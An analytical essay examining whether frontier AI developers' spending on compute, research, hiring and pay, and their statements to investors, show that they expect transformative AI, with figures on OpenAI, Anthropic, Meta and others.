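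Someone who knew Anthropic's margins could narrow the range, but they would also need to know how much Anthropic pays the cloud companies that resell its models, because part of that money is the reseller's cut and buys no computing power. Strauss and O'Reilly (2026), in *Anthropic Needs to Disclose Its Tokenomics Before Its IPO*, point out that more than 40% of Anthropic's revenue comes through Amazon's, Google's and Microsoft's marketplaces, and that Anthropic does not disclose how much it pays each of them.

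OpenAI plans to spend about $50 billion on computing in 2026, roughly three times as much as in 2025. The share it spends on research could therefore fall from 50% to 16% without the dollar amount falling.

### Most research computing is not the final training run

Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, estimate that the final training runs for released models made up 9.6% of OpenAI's R&D compute spending in 2024, or about $500 million. The figure was 12.3% at Z.ai and 22.6% at MiniMax. The rest went to experiments, generating training data, and models the companies never released.

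Denain and Wu estimate the number of calculations in each training run, divide by the number a chip actually performs in an hour, and multiply by the hourly rent. A run of 3 × 10²⁴ calculations on chips working at 25% of their top speed takes about 3.4 million chip-hours, which cost $6.7 million at $2 an hour. The same run costs $17 million at 15% of top speed and $3 an hour, and $3.6 million at 35% and $1.50. The percentages are therefore rough. The video model Hailuo 02 accounts for about 40% of MiniMax's training total, and excluding the Hailuo family lowers the company's share to about 12%.

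Heavy experimentation does not by itself show that a company is pursuing transformative AI, because companies behind the frontier also experiment heavily, even though they can copy what others have found to work. Denain and Wu expected such companies to devote a larger share of their R&D compute to final training runs. MiniMax fits that prediction but Z.ai does not, and three companies are too few to settle the question. Companies seem to need heavy experimentation to build a competitive model at all, whatever they expect the model to lead to.

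### The frontier developers' share of the world's computing power

At the end of 2025, Epoch AI's central estimates for the five largest frontier developers added up to about 6.1 million H100 equivalents.

| Developer | H100 equivalents, December 2025 | 90% range |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 million | 1.25–2.19 million |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 million | 1.01–2.55 million |
| Anthropic | 1.19 million | 0.84–1.72 million |
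| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 million | 0.61–1.64 million |
| SpaceXAI | 0.62 million | 0.55–0.70 million |

Manufacturers had sold about 20 million chips by then, but not all of them had been installed. If installation took three months, about 16 million were running and the five developers used 38% of them. If it took six months, only 12 million were running, which would raise the share to about half, although a longer delay would also lower the estimates for Google and Meta. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) concludes that the five together probably used less than half.

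Much of the rest has little to do with chatbots. About half of Google's AI computing power serves its cloud business, which includes outside customers and companies using Google's own models. Meta uses a great deal of computing power to choose which posts and advertisements people see, and in early 2025 it said most of that year's capital expenditure would go to its core business rather than generative AI. Smaller developers, companies running open-weight models, and people working on video, biology and robotics use much of what remains.

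If the five developers used about half of their computing power for research, as OpenAI did, frontier research used about a fifth of the AI computing power running worldwide. Even if all of that research was anticipatory, most of the computing power went to other uses. But how existing chips are used is weaker evidence of why companies are building new data centres, and OpenAI and Anthropic have ordered a lot of the new capacity.

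Their share is growing. In an example from Epoch AI, the two together start with 20% of the world's computing power and quadruple their computing power every year, while the world total triples. They would have about 40% after two and a half years and more than 80% after five. After that, they could keep quadrupling only if the world total did too, which would require capital expenditure to more than double every year from perhaps $1 trillion. Epoch AI argues that this would be feasible only if AI dramatically sped up economic growth. A developer that signed firm contracts for such expansion into the 2030s would be betting on transformative AI much more clearly than one that spends half its computing power on research today.

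### What a high research share shows

OpenAI's total R&D expenses in 2025, including staff and other costs, were $19 billion, or 145% of revenue. Established companies in other research-heavy industries spend a much smaller share. The drug company Eli Lilly spent 24% of its revenue on R&D in 2024, and Nvidia spent 10% in the financial year that ended in January 2025. But a company in an ordinary industry can also spend more on R&D than it earns in revenue if it is developing many products and selling few. The vaccine maker Moderna spent $4.5 billion on R&D in 2024, or 141% of its $3.2 billion revenue. Its Covid vaccine sales had collapsed, and it was paying to develop the products it hoped would replace them.

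AI developers also have to replace their products much faster than drug companies do. Suppose a drug company and an AI developer each need $10 billion worth of up-to-date know-how to sell $12 billion of products a year, and neither expects to grow. If the drug company's know-how loses 10% of its value each year and the AI developer's loses 80%, the drug company must spend $1 billion a year on research to replace what it loses, or 8% of its sales, while the AI developer must spend $8 billion, or 67%.

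These numbers are invented, but developers do seem to lose business when their models fall behind. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) attributes Anthropic's slower growth in the third quarter of 2026 largely to its models having lost ground to OpenAI's in practical use. A lot of research spending may simply be the cost of keeping existing customers.

A falling R&D share can also misleadingly suggest that a company is turning from research to sales. OpenAI's spending on R&D compute rose 60% from 2024 to 2025, from about $5 billion to $8 billion, but R&D's share of compute spending fell from 71% to 50% because spending on inference quadrupled. If the share fell again to 30% in 2026, $15 billion of the $50 billion budget would still go to research, almost twice as much as in 2025. Nvidia's R&D spending similarly rose from $7.3 billion to $12.9 billion in two years, but fell from 27%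 of revenue to 10% because sales of AI chips grew much faster.

Anthropic's cash holdings are weak evidence against the view that it is convinced a little more research would soon bring transformative AI. Parekh reports that by the end of June 2026 the company had raised $141.1 billion and still held $131.7 billion in cash and short-term investments, enough to cover its computing costs for more than three years at the third-quarter rate. A company with that conviction might be expected to spend the money faster. However, Anthropic may not have been able to, since computing power was scarce, and it also needs reserves for the contracts it has signed.

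### Spending that pays off only if AI becomes very powerful

Some research has little commercial value unless AI becomes far more capable, so spending on it should reveal more about what a company expects. One example is alignment research on AI that is too capable for people to supervise. Alignment research tries to make AI systems behave as their developers intend, and much of it is already useful commercially because customers want products they can rely on, such as coding agents that don't delete their files.

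In July 2023, OpenAI said it would give a new safety team, called "superalignment", 20% of the computing power it had secured so far, over four years. Fortune reported in May 2024 that the team had never received it, and OpenAI disbanded the team that month. Because the promise covered only computing power already secured, it would have shrunk as a share of the total as OpenAI grew. If the baseline was the roughly 103,000 H100 equivalents that OpenAI was using at the end of 2023, 20% would have been about 21,000, or just over 1% of what the company had two years later. The computing power that safety researchers actually get is much stronger evidence than what a company says it will spend on safety.

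Containment, or keeping a model under development from reaching outside computers, does not by itself show that a developer expects transformative AI. A developer expecting only ordinary growth would also want to contain a model that can break into other companies' systems, because it could get the developer sued even if it could not transform the economy.

Anthropic may also do safety research because its founders wrote that aim into its charter. According to Anthropic's *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the company is a public benefit corporation, so its directors must balance shareholders' financial interests against its stated purpose of developing advanced AI responsibly for humanity's long-term benefit. It may therefore spend more on safety than its forecasts alone would justify.

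### Paying for AI to do AI research

Mowshowitz reads Anthropic's prospectus as depending on "closing the loop", in which AI does the research that produces better AI. This is one of the main ways people expect transformative AI to arrive, so a company that spends heavily on it is at least working on something that could lead there. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reported in October 2026 that OpenAI researchers' use of coding agents, valued at the prices outside customers pay, had been doubling roughly every month. That growth can't last long, since a year of it would multiply usage about 4,000-fold. The computing power also costs OpenAI less than the list price.

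Ordinary companies automate expensive work too. Anthropic spent about $2.9 billion in 2025 on staff and everything else apart from computing, so tools that made its researchers much more productive could pay for themselves without any wider transformation. By using these tools, the researchers also test a product the company sells. Mowshowitz reports that Anthropic tells investors it will lose to its rivals if it doesn't close the loop by using AI to improve AI. That gives even someone who doubts the results will be transformative a reason to spend.

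A developer's response to AI making its researchers more productive would help to separate these motives. If the same researchers could do twice as much with AI, a company that mainly wanted to cut costs would spend less on research. A company preparing for transformative AI would probably buy more computing power to run the additional experiments, and so would a company racing its competitors.

Anthropic has also set a threshold for AI dramatically speeding up progress, and Rijo reports that reaching it would trigger extra safety rules for the company. A company that thought the threshold was only a slogan would have little reason to risk that burden.

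### Anthropic's training delay

Amodei announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* on November 30, 2026, that Anthropic had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, until January, to improve security and alignment. Pretraining is the first and usually largest stage of building a model. Amodei said no incident had prompted the delay. As an experiment, Anthropic would also wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for research into making AI more capable.

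This probably costs Anthropic only a modest amount, though it may at first look like a company giving up money because it takes powerful AI seriously. Smaller-scale research continues, and most research computing is unaffected if final training runs take as small a share of Anthropic's R&D compute as they did of OpenAI's in 2024. Anthropic can also use the idle chips to serve customers, at a time when it has been paying extra for capacity.

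The larger cost comes from selling the next model later. At Anthropic's October run rate of $81 billion a year, six weeks of sales come to about $9.3 billion. If the new model would have raised sales by 10%, a six-week delay costs a little over $900 million, plus the revenue from any customers who leave for a rival in the meantime. The effect on AI progress looks even smaller. Forecasters at the AI Futures Project estimated in December that the delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days.

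Reputation might be worth that much. Bloomberg's *Global Capitalism Bets It All on AI Future Alarming Voters* (2026) reports that critics have long accused Anthropic of "doom marketing", or advertising its products by stressing how dangerous they are. In June 2026, days after filing confidentially to sell shares, the company argued that the world should have the option to slow or pause frontier AI. But it announced the training delay at the end of the month in which it sold those shares, too late to raise the price much. Mowshowitz also thinks Anthropic plays down both the danger and its willingness to pay for safety in the prospectus. We would expect the opposite if the talk of danger were aimed mainly at investors. It could still have been aimed at governments, customers and potential employees.

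Amodei's essay proposes a law that would make developers wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. The company makes the proposal more credible by going first, and a wait that bound every developer would hurt Anthropic less than waiting alone. Mowshowitz had concluded from the October prospectus that Anthropic would not slow down on its own, so the delay, though short, departed from that position.

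Six more weeks of alignment work could also be ordinary quality control. Mowshowitz writes that people disliked several of Anthropic's 2026 models, and a model that follows instructions more reliably should sell better.

The 14-day wait is harder to explain as quality control, because Anthropic can sell the model in the meantime. How much a developer gives up by waiting depends on how much new models speed up research. A developer that believes the speedup is large is giving up something valuable, but one that doesn't can make the same promise while giving up almost nothing.

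A company that expects transformative AI might be as likely to hurry as to delay, either because it wants to win the market or because it trusts itself more than its rivals to build the technology safely. A company's refusal to delay is therefore poor evidence that it expects only ordinary growth.

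## Research output and hiring

Computing budgets show how much developers spend on research but reveal little about what they are researching. Papers, patents and job postings might show more, and most of them are public. The *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), a yearly survey by Stanford University's HAI institute, collects most of the usual counts of these.

| Measure | Latest count | Change in a year | Method |
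|---|---|---|---|
| AI papers | about 258,000 in 2024 | up 6% | Software sorts English-language papers by title and abstract |
| AI patents granted | 131,121 in 2024 | up 8% | Records from patent offices worldwide |
| Notable AI models | 95 in 2025 | down 3% | Epoch AI picks them by hand |

The hyperscalers' capital expenditure rose by half in 2024, so published research is clearly growing more slowly than AI spending. Little of the money may be going to research, but the publication counts are too poor to confirm this.

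### Why the counts mislead

The AI Index finds AI papers with software that compares each title and abstract with a list of 15,000 computing topics. Whether a paper counts as AI therefore depends partly on its wording. A hospital statistician who predicted readmissions in 2013 might have called the method regression, and might call it machine learning today. Changes in how the AI Index counts papers can matter even more. Its 2023 edition, which used a different database, counted almost 500,000 AI papers for 2021, nearly twice as many as the latest edition counts for 2024.

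AI tools also make papers quicker to write. In *Scientific Production in the Era of Large Language Models* (2025), Kusumegi and colleagues judged from the wording of abstracts which scientists had started using language models. Those scientists posted about a third more papers on the main preprint site for physics and computer science than similar scientists who had not. Conference submissions are especially easy to inflate. NeurIPS, the largest AI conference, received about 21,600 papers in 2025, 38% more than the year before, and nobody knows how much of the increase was extra research. The AI Index tracks conference attendance instead, but organisers struggle to count people who attend online.

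Patents partly reflect legal strategy. A patent gives its owner the sole right to use an invention for a limited time, but the owner has to publish how it works. One company may keep a training method secret to avoid publishing it, while another patents everything it can so that it can countersue if sued. Patent offices also take years to examine applications, so many of the patents they granted in 2024 cover work from before ChatGPT's release in late 2022. These patents may have little to do with transformative AI. The AI Index's examples include a way to divide servers among online services and a system for marking hazards on maps.

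Epoch AI lists a model as notable if, for example, it advanced the state of the art or attracted many citations. A company can get a high count by releasing models often, whatever it spends on research. Meta's AI laboratory had about a million H100 equivalents at the end of 2025 but released only three notable models that year, one fewer than DeepSeek, a much smaller Chinese developer.

Late additions to the list can reverse a trend. The AI Index's main report, which uses a February 2026 copy of the list, has 50 American and 30 Chinese models for 2025. The web version, Stanford HAI's *Research and Development*, has 59 and 35. Those 14 extra models would turn the 3% fall into a rise of about 11%, unless Epoch AI has also added models for 2024.

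Counts of research staff depend on who is included. The AI Index counts about 221,000 AI authors and inventors in the United States in 2025, all with visible work such as papers, datasets or models. *Identifying the AI Development Workforce*, from CSET, a Georgetown University research centre, puts the country's AI development workforce at about 519,000 in March 2026. That figure includes anyone whose job needs specialist knowledge and contributes directly to building AI systems. Anthropic's entire staff would be only 1% or 2% of either total, so a hiring surge at the frontier developers would barely change these counts.

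### Research that nobody publishes

The companies whose research matters most here publish little of it. Industry produced 87 of the 95 notable models in 2025, but only 11.5% of the 2024 papers with known author affiliations. Its share of the year's 100 most-cited AI papers fell from 19 in 2022 to six in 2024. Some of that fall may come from companies writing more papers with universities, which the AI Index counts separately. Google alone had seven papers on the 2024 list, so at least one must have been a joint paper.

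A company that becomes more secretive can publish less even while doing more research. Suppose a company completes 200 research projects a year and publishes 80% of them, or 160 papers. If it triples its research to 600 projects but publishes only 20% to keep its ideas from rivals, its output falls to 120 papers. Google DeepMind has become more secretive. The Financial Times reported in April 2025 that DeepMind had made it harder for its researchers to publish and was holding back "strategic" papers on generative AI for six months.

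Secrecy doesn't show that a company expects transformative AI, because a company expecting only ordinary profits would also hide methods its rivals could copy.

Staff numbers are becoming a worse measure of research too, because AI agents now do some of the work. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that by mid-August the company's research organisation was running agents for 3.1 eight-hour workdays for every workday its people put in. Before June, the agents had run for less time than the people worked. An agent's workday is worth less than a person's, though. On tasks that would take a person four to eight hours, researchers had to step in at least once in more than half of the successful attempts. Still, the number of experiments per researcher was the highest since OpenAI began tracking it in January 2025, partly because researchers had more computing power. OpenAI can therefore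 expand its research without hiring more researchers or publishing more papers.

### Sorting research by subject

Even a perfect count would measure only the volume of research. A company that doubled its research on making chatbots cheaper would look the same as one that doubled its research on AI far more capable than today's.

Sorting the work by purpose would be more useful. For each paper or job, an analyst could ask whether the work would be worth paying for if AI never became much more capable than it is now. Work on making a model cheaper to run would be, but most work on how people could supervise an AI much more capable than themselves would not. Epoch AI's classification of AI research, which OpenAI uses to track its agents, sorts work by activity instead. Its six phases run from deciding what to work on to communicating the findings, and a project could go through all six whatever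 its purpose.

Much frontier research both prepares for transformative AI and supports ordinary commercial growth. In a job advertisement titled *Research Engineer, Frontier Evals & Environments*, OpenAI seeks someone to build environments that "drive progress towards safe AGI/ASI" (ASI is artificial superintelligence). The team also brings the resulting abilities to "the products people use". Researchers in this role have built SWE-Lancer, which tests AI on paid freelance programming jobs, and PaperBench, which tests whether AI can reproduce AI research. An analyst could reasonably classify SWE-Lancer as work on present products and PaperBench as work on future systems, but assigning the job to either category would be arbitrary.

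When some jobs serve both purposes, the analyst can only give a range. If 60 of 100 jobs clearly improve present products, 10 matter mainly for much more capable systems and 30 do both, the share of work aimed at future systems is between 10% and 40%. It would also help if two analysts sorted the same jobs separately. If they often disagree, the result depends mostly on who did the sorting.

The boundary also moves over time. Research on agents that could work alone for hours would have looked speculative in 2022, but companies now sell such agents. Analysts should therefore judge a project by what customers would have paid for when it began. They should judge a job advertisement by the tasks it lists and ignore the slogans, since any company can easily mention AGI. For example, Alibaba lists a passion for AGI as an advantage for applicants to one of its robotics jobs (Wu, Denain and Ho,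 *What we learned from 1,604 Chinese AI job postings*, 2026).

Safety headcounts can miss research aimed at future systems, because a company preparing for transformative AI could put most of its researchers to work on building it. So even if the people working on AI safety could all fit on one transatlantic flight, as Olson (2026) roughly estimated in *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don't*, a small safety team is poor evidence that a company expects only ordinary growth.

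### What frontier developers are hiring for

*What do frontier AI companies' job postings reveal about their plans?* (Denain and Hutcheson, 2026) examined the open jobs at OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Google DeepMind in early March 2026. The largest category at OpenAI and Anthropic was "go-to-market", which covers sales and helping customers use AI. The last row of the table is the difference between the two rows above it.

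| Share of open jobs | Anthropic, 2025 | Anthropic, 2026 | OpenAI, 2025 | OpenAI, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All go-to-market | 17% | 31% | 18% | 28% |
| Technical help for customers adopting AI | 5% | 11% | 11% | 17% |
| Other go-to-market | 12% | 20% | 7% | 11% |

Research made up 12% of open jobs at Anthropic and 7% at OpenAI. For infrastructure, the study mostly gives job counts rather than percentages. OpenAI listed 21 jobs in chip development, 3% of its openings. That implies roughly 700 openings in total, about 50 of them in research. Anthropic listed no chip jobs, but it was seeking three lawyers to negotiate data-centre contracts and engineers to oversee the outside firms designing and building the centres.

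The rise in sales hiring is weak evidence of ordinary commercial growth. A company hires salespeople for customers it expects in the next year or two, and it can stop hiring at any time, so these jobs show little about what it expects in 2030. A developer that expects transformative AI also needs revenue in the meantime to pay for computing power. Denain and Hutcheson infer from the adoption jobs that customers are struggling to make full use of AI, which fits Amodei's doubts about how fast customers will start paying.

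Job postings can easily understate research hiring. Denain and Hutcheson point out that one posting may lead to one hire, ten or none. A company might keep one general advertisement for research engineers open all year but post a separate sales job for each city. Companies also approach well-known researchers directly. And research openings can grow in number while shrinking as a share of all openings, just as OpenAI's research computing grew while its share of the computing budget fell. A company that goes from 200 open jobs, 20% of them in research, to 700 open jobs, 7% of them in research, has increased its research openings from 40 to 49.

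The shares also depend on how jobs are categorized. Many of the adoption jobs are for engineers, and without them OpenAI's go-to-market share drops from 28% to 11%. *Three AI Labs, 708 Open Roles, And a Glimpse of the Future*, a separate count, puts alignment under research but AI safety under security, so similar jobs could fall into different categories.

Comparisons between companies are harder still. Google's existing sales staff sell DeepMind's models, so DeepMind's own postings show almost nothing about sales. DeepSeek had only one sales job among 47 postings, but the hedge fund High-Flyer funds it, so it may not need much revenue yet. Even the average experience required depends on how analysts treat postings that don't state a number. Wu and colleagues found that American developers asked for an average of 5.5 years and Chinese ones for 1.6, but the Chinese figure rose to 3.4 when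 they excluded those postings.

Epoch AI's *Leading AI companies* now includes a daily archive of Anthropic's and OpenAI's job postings, which could support a better test. If OpenAI responded to its flat autumn revenue by posting fewer sales jobs but no fewer research jobs, that would be some evidence of anticipation or rivalry.

### Pay and competition for researchers

Anthropic grew from about 940 employees at the end of 2024 to about 5,300 at the end of September 2026, or about 2.7-fold a year, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Reached 5,300 Employees as Revenue per Employee Topped $6.6 Million* (2026). Sales grew much faster. Yearly revenue per employee rose from $1.4 million to $6.6 million in the twelve months to September, so present business is enough to explain the hiring. Pasricha's *The Hiring Boom at AI Companies* reports that Anthropic's staff grew even faster in 2023, from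 85 to 300. The company was selling far less then, but start-ups of every kind hire before they have many customers.

Pay is also very high. Anthropic spent $1.7 billion on its employees in the third quarter of 2026, or about $107,000 per person per month (Kabir, *Anthropic's employee bill hit $1.7 billion in one quarter*, 2026). OpenAI's British company had an average of 110 staff in 2025, who cost about £2.3 million each (Ingham, *Staff at OpenAI's UK arm cost £2.3m each on average in 2025*, 2026).

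These averages include staff who do no research, and much of the pay is in shares. Anthropic's personnel costs rose by about $2.6 billion from the first half of 2025 to the first half of 2026, and share-based pay accounted for $1.9 billion of the increase. The cost of an employee therefore partly reflects how highly investors value the company.

Researchers are also worth a lot to a company that spends heavily on computing power. At Anthropic's third-quarter rate of spending, a researcher who found a way to get the same results with 1% less computing power would save the company about $400 million a year. Even a company expecting only ordinary growth could sensibly pay tens of millions of dollars for someone with a good chance of doing that.

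Competition pushes pay up because each company has to beat what its rivals would offer. Keenable's *Frontier AI researcher moves since 2025* lists 33 publicly reported moves between five developers from January 2025 to August 2026, and many others probably never became public. Companies can bid up pay in this way without expecting AI to transform the economy, just as football clubs bid against each other for star players.

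The largest offers are harder to explain. Meta recruited one researcher with a package reportedly worth more than $1 billion, and the researcher left in September 2026 after only a year, according to Kabir. Saving 1% of Meta's planned capital expenditure for 2026 would be worth about $1.4 billion, so even this offer could have made commercial sense. But Meta could not have known that one person would save it so much. It may have been overconfident, or willing to pay extra to keep the researcher away from its rivals.

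Who developers hire may reveal more about their expectations than how much they pay. OpenAI aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028. A company confident of having one by then should pay heavily for experienced people now and spend little on training graduates who will need years to become as good. A company expecting ordinary growth has more reason to train graduates as well. American developers do ask for a lot of experience, but this may be because they are growing too fast to train anyone.

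## What companies and surveys say about the reasons for spending

Executives at public companies explain their AI spending to investors on quarterly earnings calls, where they present results and answer analysts' questions. Companies that want to list their shares must first publish a prospectus, which also covers the reasons for spending. Executives give these reasons more directly in both places than in financial accounts, but they know that investors, staff and rivals will hear or read what they say.

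### Optimism about AI and investment

Kalyani and Li, economists at the Federal Reserve Banks of St Louis and San Francisco, used these calls to test whether companies that are optimistic about AI also invest more. They picked out every sentence containing at least one of 14 terms, such as "AI", "ChatGPT", "machine learning" and "neural network". They then counted the positive words in those sentences, subtracted the negative ones, and divided by the number of sentences in the whole call. If a call has 400 sentences, and those about AI contain 25 positive words and 5 negative ones, it scores 20/400, or 0.05. A company can raise its score by sounding more positive about AI or by talking about it more.

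Kalyani and Li count a company as "AI-positive" in a given quarter if its score is more than one standard deviation above the average since 2012. Hardly any companies met this threshold in 2016, but almost a quarter did by the third quarter of 2025, including Microsoft, Meta, Amazon, Alphabet, Nvidia, Apple and Tesla.

In the first three quarters of 2025, investment by AI-positive companies grew about 25 percentage points faster than investment by other companies, although it had grown more slowly in 2023. AI-positive companies accounted for all the growth in public companies' capital expenditure and R&D since early 2024, while other companies' capital expenditure shrank slightly. Of the 11 percentage points that AI-positive companies contributed to the growth of capital expenditure in 2025, 10 came from companies in the top 1% by assets, mainly Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta. Of the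 8 points that AI-positive companies contributed to the growth of R&D, 7 came from the largest companies.

Optimism alone explains little of the investment, because hundreds of smaller companies were also AI-positive and together they added only one point. Spending may also cause the optimism, since a company putting tens of billions of dollars into data centres has to talk about AI a lot and will describe its plans positively.

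The score can't separate current demand from expectations of transformative AI either. An executive who is pleased with this quarter's AI sales can score the same as one who is pleased that AI will soon do every job. The score also misses some of the clearest talk of transformative AI, because the search terms leave out "superintelligence" and "AGI". On Meta's October 2025 call, Zuckerberg explained why the company was building early in case superintelligence came soon. None of those sentences contained a search term, so they slightly lowered Meta's score by making the call longer.

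Kalyani and Li conclude from what executives said on the calls that the largest companies appear to be responding to current and expected demand for AI. The sentiment scores don't test this conclusion.

### Reasons on earnings calls

Alphabet and Amazon both emphasised customer demand in the autumn of 2025. Alphabet told investors it was "continuing to invest aggressively due to the demand we're experiencing from cloud customers" and that it also saw growth opportunities across the company. Amazon said it was investing "to support demand for AI and core services". Its explanation had changed little a year later, when Jassy described its capacity as largely sold out into 2028.

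Meta has explained its spending differently, partly because it has mostly built data centres for its own apps, while Amazon and Alphabet rent out computing power and can point to orders. The evidence Wachter and Wachter used to estimate 2027 spending reflects this difference. For Amazon they relied on AI developers' commitments to use its chips, for Alphabet on agreements to supply chips, for Microsoft on signed leases, and for Oracle on new financing and a forecast that revenue would rise from $67 billion to $90 billion. For Meta they cited only its stated intention to keep raising investment alongside its Superintelligence Labs. A company without outside orders has to justify its data centres some other way, so Meta's talk of superintelligence doesn't show that Zuckerberg believes in it more than Jassy does.

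In July 2025 Zuckerberg told investors he was "extremely optimistic" about superintelligence and introduced the new laboratory that would build it (Meta, 2025). He expected superintelligence "sooner rather than later", but probably not for years, according to Axios' *Meta shares soar 10% on big earnings beat as Zuckerberg predicts "superintelligence"* (2025).

In October 2025, Mark Zuckerberg argued that Meta should build computing capacity early and use any spare capacity in its core business. In the worst case, he said, Meta would slow construction "while we grow into what we build" (Meta, *Third Quarter 2025 Results Conference Call*, 2025). On the same call, Meta's chief financial officer, Susan Li, gave a more ordinary reason for spending, which was that the company's computing needs had grown well beyond what it had expected a quarter earlier.

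By July 2026 Zuckerberg was investing "to meet the demand". He said other companies were offering to buy Meta's computing power for much more than it had paid, and Li said the industry had "underbuilt historically" for the spread of AI (Meta's *Second Quarter 2026 Results Conference Call* (2026)). Zuckerberg still talked about superintelligence, but mostly as something Meta would deliver to people through products such as glasses. In October he told investors that "our investments are paying off" (Gerut's *Meta's revenue surges 26% to $64.6 billion* (2026)). He also planned to make Muse, Meta's personal AI agent, use computing power ten times more efficiently within a year, and expected it to be highly profitable within several years (东方财富网's *Muse点燃AI增长新叙事* (2026)).

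Meta has therefore given two reasons for much the same spending. In October 2025 it told investors that capital expenditure would grow by notably more in 2026, and on the same call Zuckerberg argued for building ahead of superintelligence. By the time much of that money had been spent, Meta's main reason was demand. Zuckerberg may have found a reason investors liked better. But ordinary business was always his fallback, and Meta may have been using it.

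Even Zuckerberg's reason for turning down buyers for Meta's computing power was commercial. He said it would be "foolish" to sell it all for a short-term profit, because the company expected higher margins from selling AI services than from renting out chips.

Meta's plans for 2028 are more cautious than its language about superintelligence. Li said the company was trying to get as much capacity as possible for 2026 and 2027. For later years, it would prepare buildings and networks but wait to decide on servers until it knew how fast people were adopting AI. Since equipment makes up about two-thirds of the cost of an AI data centre, waiting postpones most of the expense. At Epoch AI's estimate of $38 billion per gigawatt, Meta could prepare a one-gigawatt site for roughly $13 billion and put off spending the other $25 billion.

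A company certain that superintelligence would arrive by 2028 would have good reason to order the chips now, while they are scarce. Meta's approach makes more sense for a company that thinks superintelligence is possible but doesn't want to bet everything on it. It would also suit a company whose only doubt was how quickly advertising and cloud sales would grow.

### What a prospectus adds

American law gives companies more reason to be careful in a prospectus than on an earnings call. If a prospectus contains an important false statement or omits an important fact, investors who bought the shares can sue, usually without having to prove that the company meant to mislead them. The law protects many forecasts made on earnings calls if the company warns that results may differ, but not forecasts made in a company's first public sale of shares. However, the cover of Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration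 Statement* (2026) carries the standard notice that no regulator has passed judgement on the prospectus's accuracy.

The threat of lawsuits also encourages companies to warn about too much. Investors who lose money may sue over a danger the company left out, but they have little reason to sue over a warning about one that never materialised. *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the S-1 devotes about 94 of its roughly 300 pages to risks, including the possibility that AI could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". A lawyer might include that warning even if the company's leaders thought the chance was tiny.

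Nolan calls the disclosures in Anthropic's filing perhaps the wildest any company has made before listing its shares, while Mowshowitz thinks Anthropic mentions existential risk only briefly and tries to sound like a normal company. Both descriptions are reasonable. Few companies warn about human extinction at all, but the filing's warning is much milder than Amodei's estimate of a 10% to 25% chance that AI will destroy humanity.

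Statements about what is already happening are better evidence than warnings about what might happen. Anthropic tells investors that its models write "a large and growing share of our code" and increasingly do its research, including safety research. The company's own records would show if that were untrue, whereas no outcome would disprove a warning that AI "could" cause a catastrophe.

IT之家's *Anthropic警示：AI递归自我改进近在眼前* (2026) reports that Anthropic added a warning to its amended prospectus of November 2, a week after the first public filing, that it might soon reach its own threshold for faster AI progress. Anthropic bases the warning on internal measurements and on what it expects from its next generation of models, and says that no existing model has crossed the threshold. It also admits that it has previously noticed a large acceleration in its research only afterwards.

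The admission is embarrassing and adds little to the sales pitch, which makes the warning more believable as an account of what people inside the company think. It is also a reason to trust their judgement less, because people who missed one acceleration could misjudge the next. IT之家 notes that sceptics see such filings as partly advertising. If this one is, Anthropic weakens it by also saying that it won't let Claude design frontier models without effective human oversight, even if that becomes technically possible.

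The filing's discussion of demand sounds much more like an ordinary company's. According to Kahn, Anthropic says that "we must grow our customer base and expand revenue rapidly" to meet its computing commitments, and that it expects revenue growth to slow. This forecast doesn't contradict the warning about faster AI progress, because revenue in the first half of 2026 was 1,300% higher than a year earlier, and no company could keep that up for long, with or without transformative AI.

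To reduce the risk of having too much capacity, Anthropic has been offering business customers discounts if they sign multi-year contracts they can't cancel. A company convinced that demand would soon far exceed supply would have less reason to offer discounts now.

### What surveys measure

Surveys of business customers mostly ask how they use AI today. Kalyani and Li report that about a third of American companies with at least 250 employees were using AI, based on the Census Bureau's survey for February 2026. In the first half of 2026, the analyst firm Futurum Group surveyed 820 people who make decisions about AI platforms. Their most common measures of success were productivity (55%) and lower costs (51%), according to the firm's *Will Anthropic's Draft S-1 Ignite a New Phase*.

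These answers are compatible with almost any future, because "productivity" could mean writing emails a little faster or running a department with half the staff. The respondents are also mostly buying AI, so we can learn little from their answers about why hyperscalers are building data centres, except that customers seem to want measurable savings.

Investors have been more doubtful about the spending. In Bank of America's November 2025 survey of fund managers, the share who thought companies were investing too much exceeded the share who thought they were investing too little by 20 percentage points, the first such result in about twenty years. But the question covers companies' investment in general, and a fund manager could expect transformative AI and still think shareholders won't get their money back.

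AI researchers' forecasts can depend heavily on how the question is worded. In late 2023, Grace and colleagues surveyed 2,778 people who had published at leading AI conferences and journals, for *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*. They asked some when machines working without human help would outdo people at every *task*, at lower cost, and the combined answers gave a 50% chance by 2047. They asked others when machines would be able to do every *occupation* better and more cheaply, and the 50% date was 2116. An occupation is made up of tasks, so the second date should not be later than the first, but it was 69 years later.

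Amodei's hunch is that a "country of geniuses" will arrive long before either date. Some of the gap is probably real disagreement, but researchers would also give earlier dates today, after three more years of fast progress. The questions differ too, because Amodei's geniuses would not need to be able to lay bricks. Grace and colleagues told respondents to think about feasibility and ignore adoption, but a company deciding how many chips to buy also needs to know when customers will pay.

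Economists are often more cautious than AI executives. Acemoglu's estimate of AI's effect on productivity is about a seventh of the GDP gain by 2030 in Wachter and Wachter's moderate scenario, but it is one economist's estimate and dates from 2024.

Spenders and outsiders disagree much less about the near future. In October 2026 Meta forecast revenue of $73–76 billion for the next quarter, while analysts expected $73.75 billion. Analysts' forecasts of capital expenditure are also getting closer to Amodei's. Gerut reports that Melissa Otto, an analyst at S&P Global, expects technology companies' spending to rise from $790 billion in 2026 to $1.2 trillion in 2027. If spending kept growing at that rate, it would reach about $1.8 trillion in 2028 and $2.8 trillion in 2029. Extending analysts' estimates now gives roughly Amodei's forecast of "multiple trillions a year by 2028 or 2029", without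 any separate assumption about what AI will be able to do.

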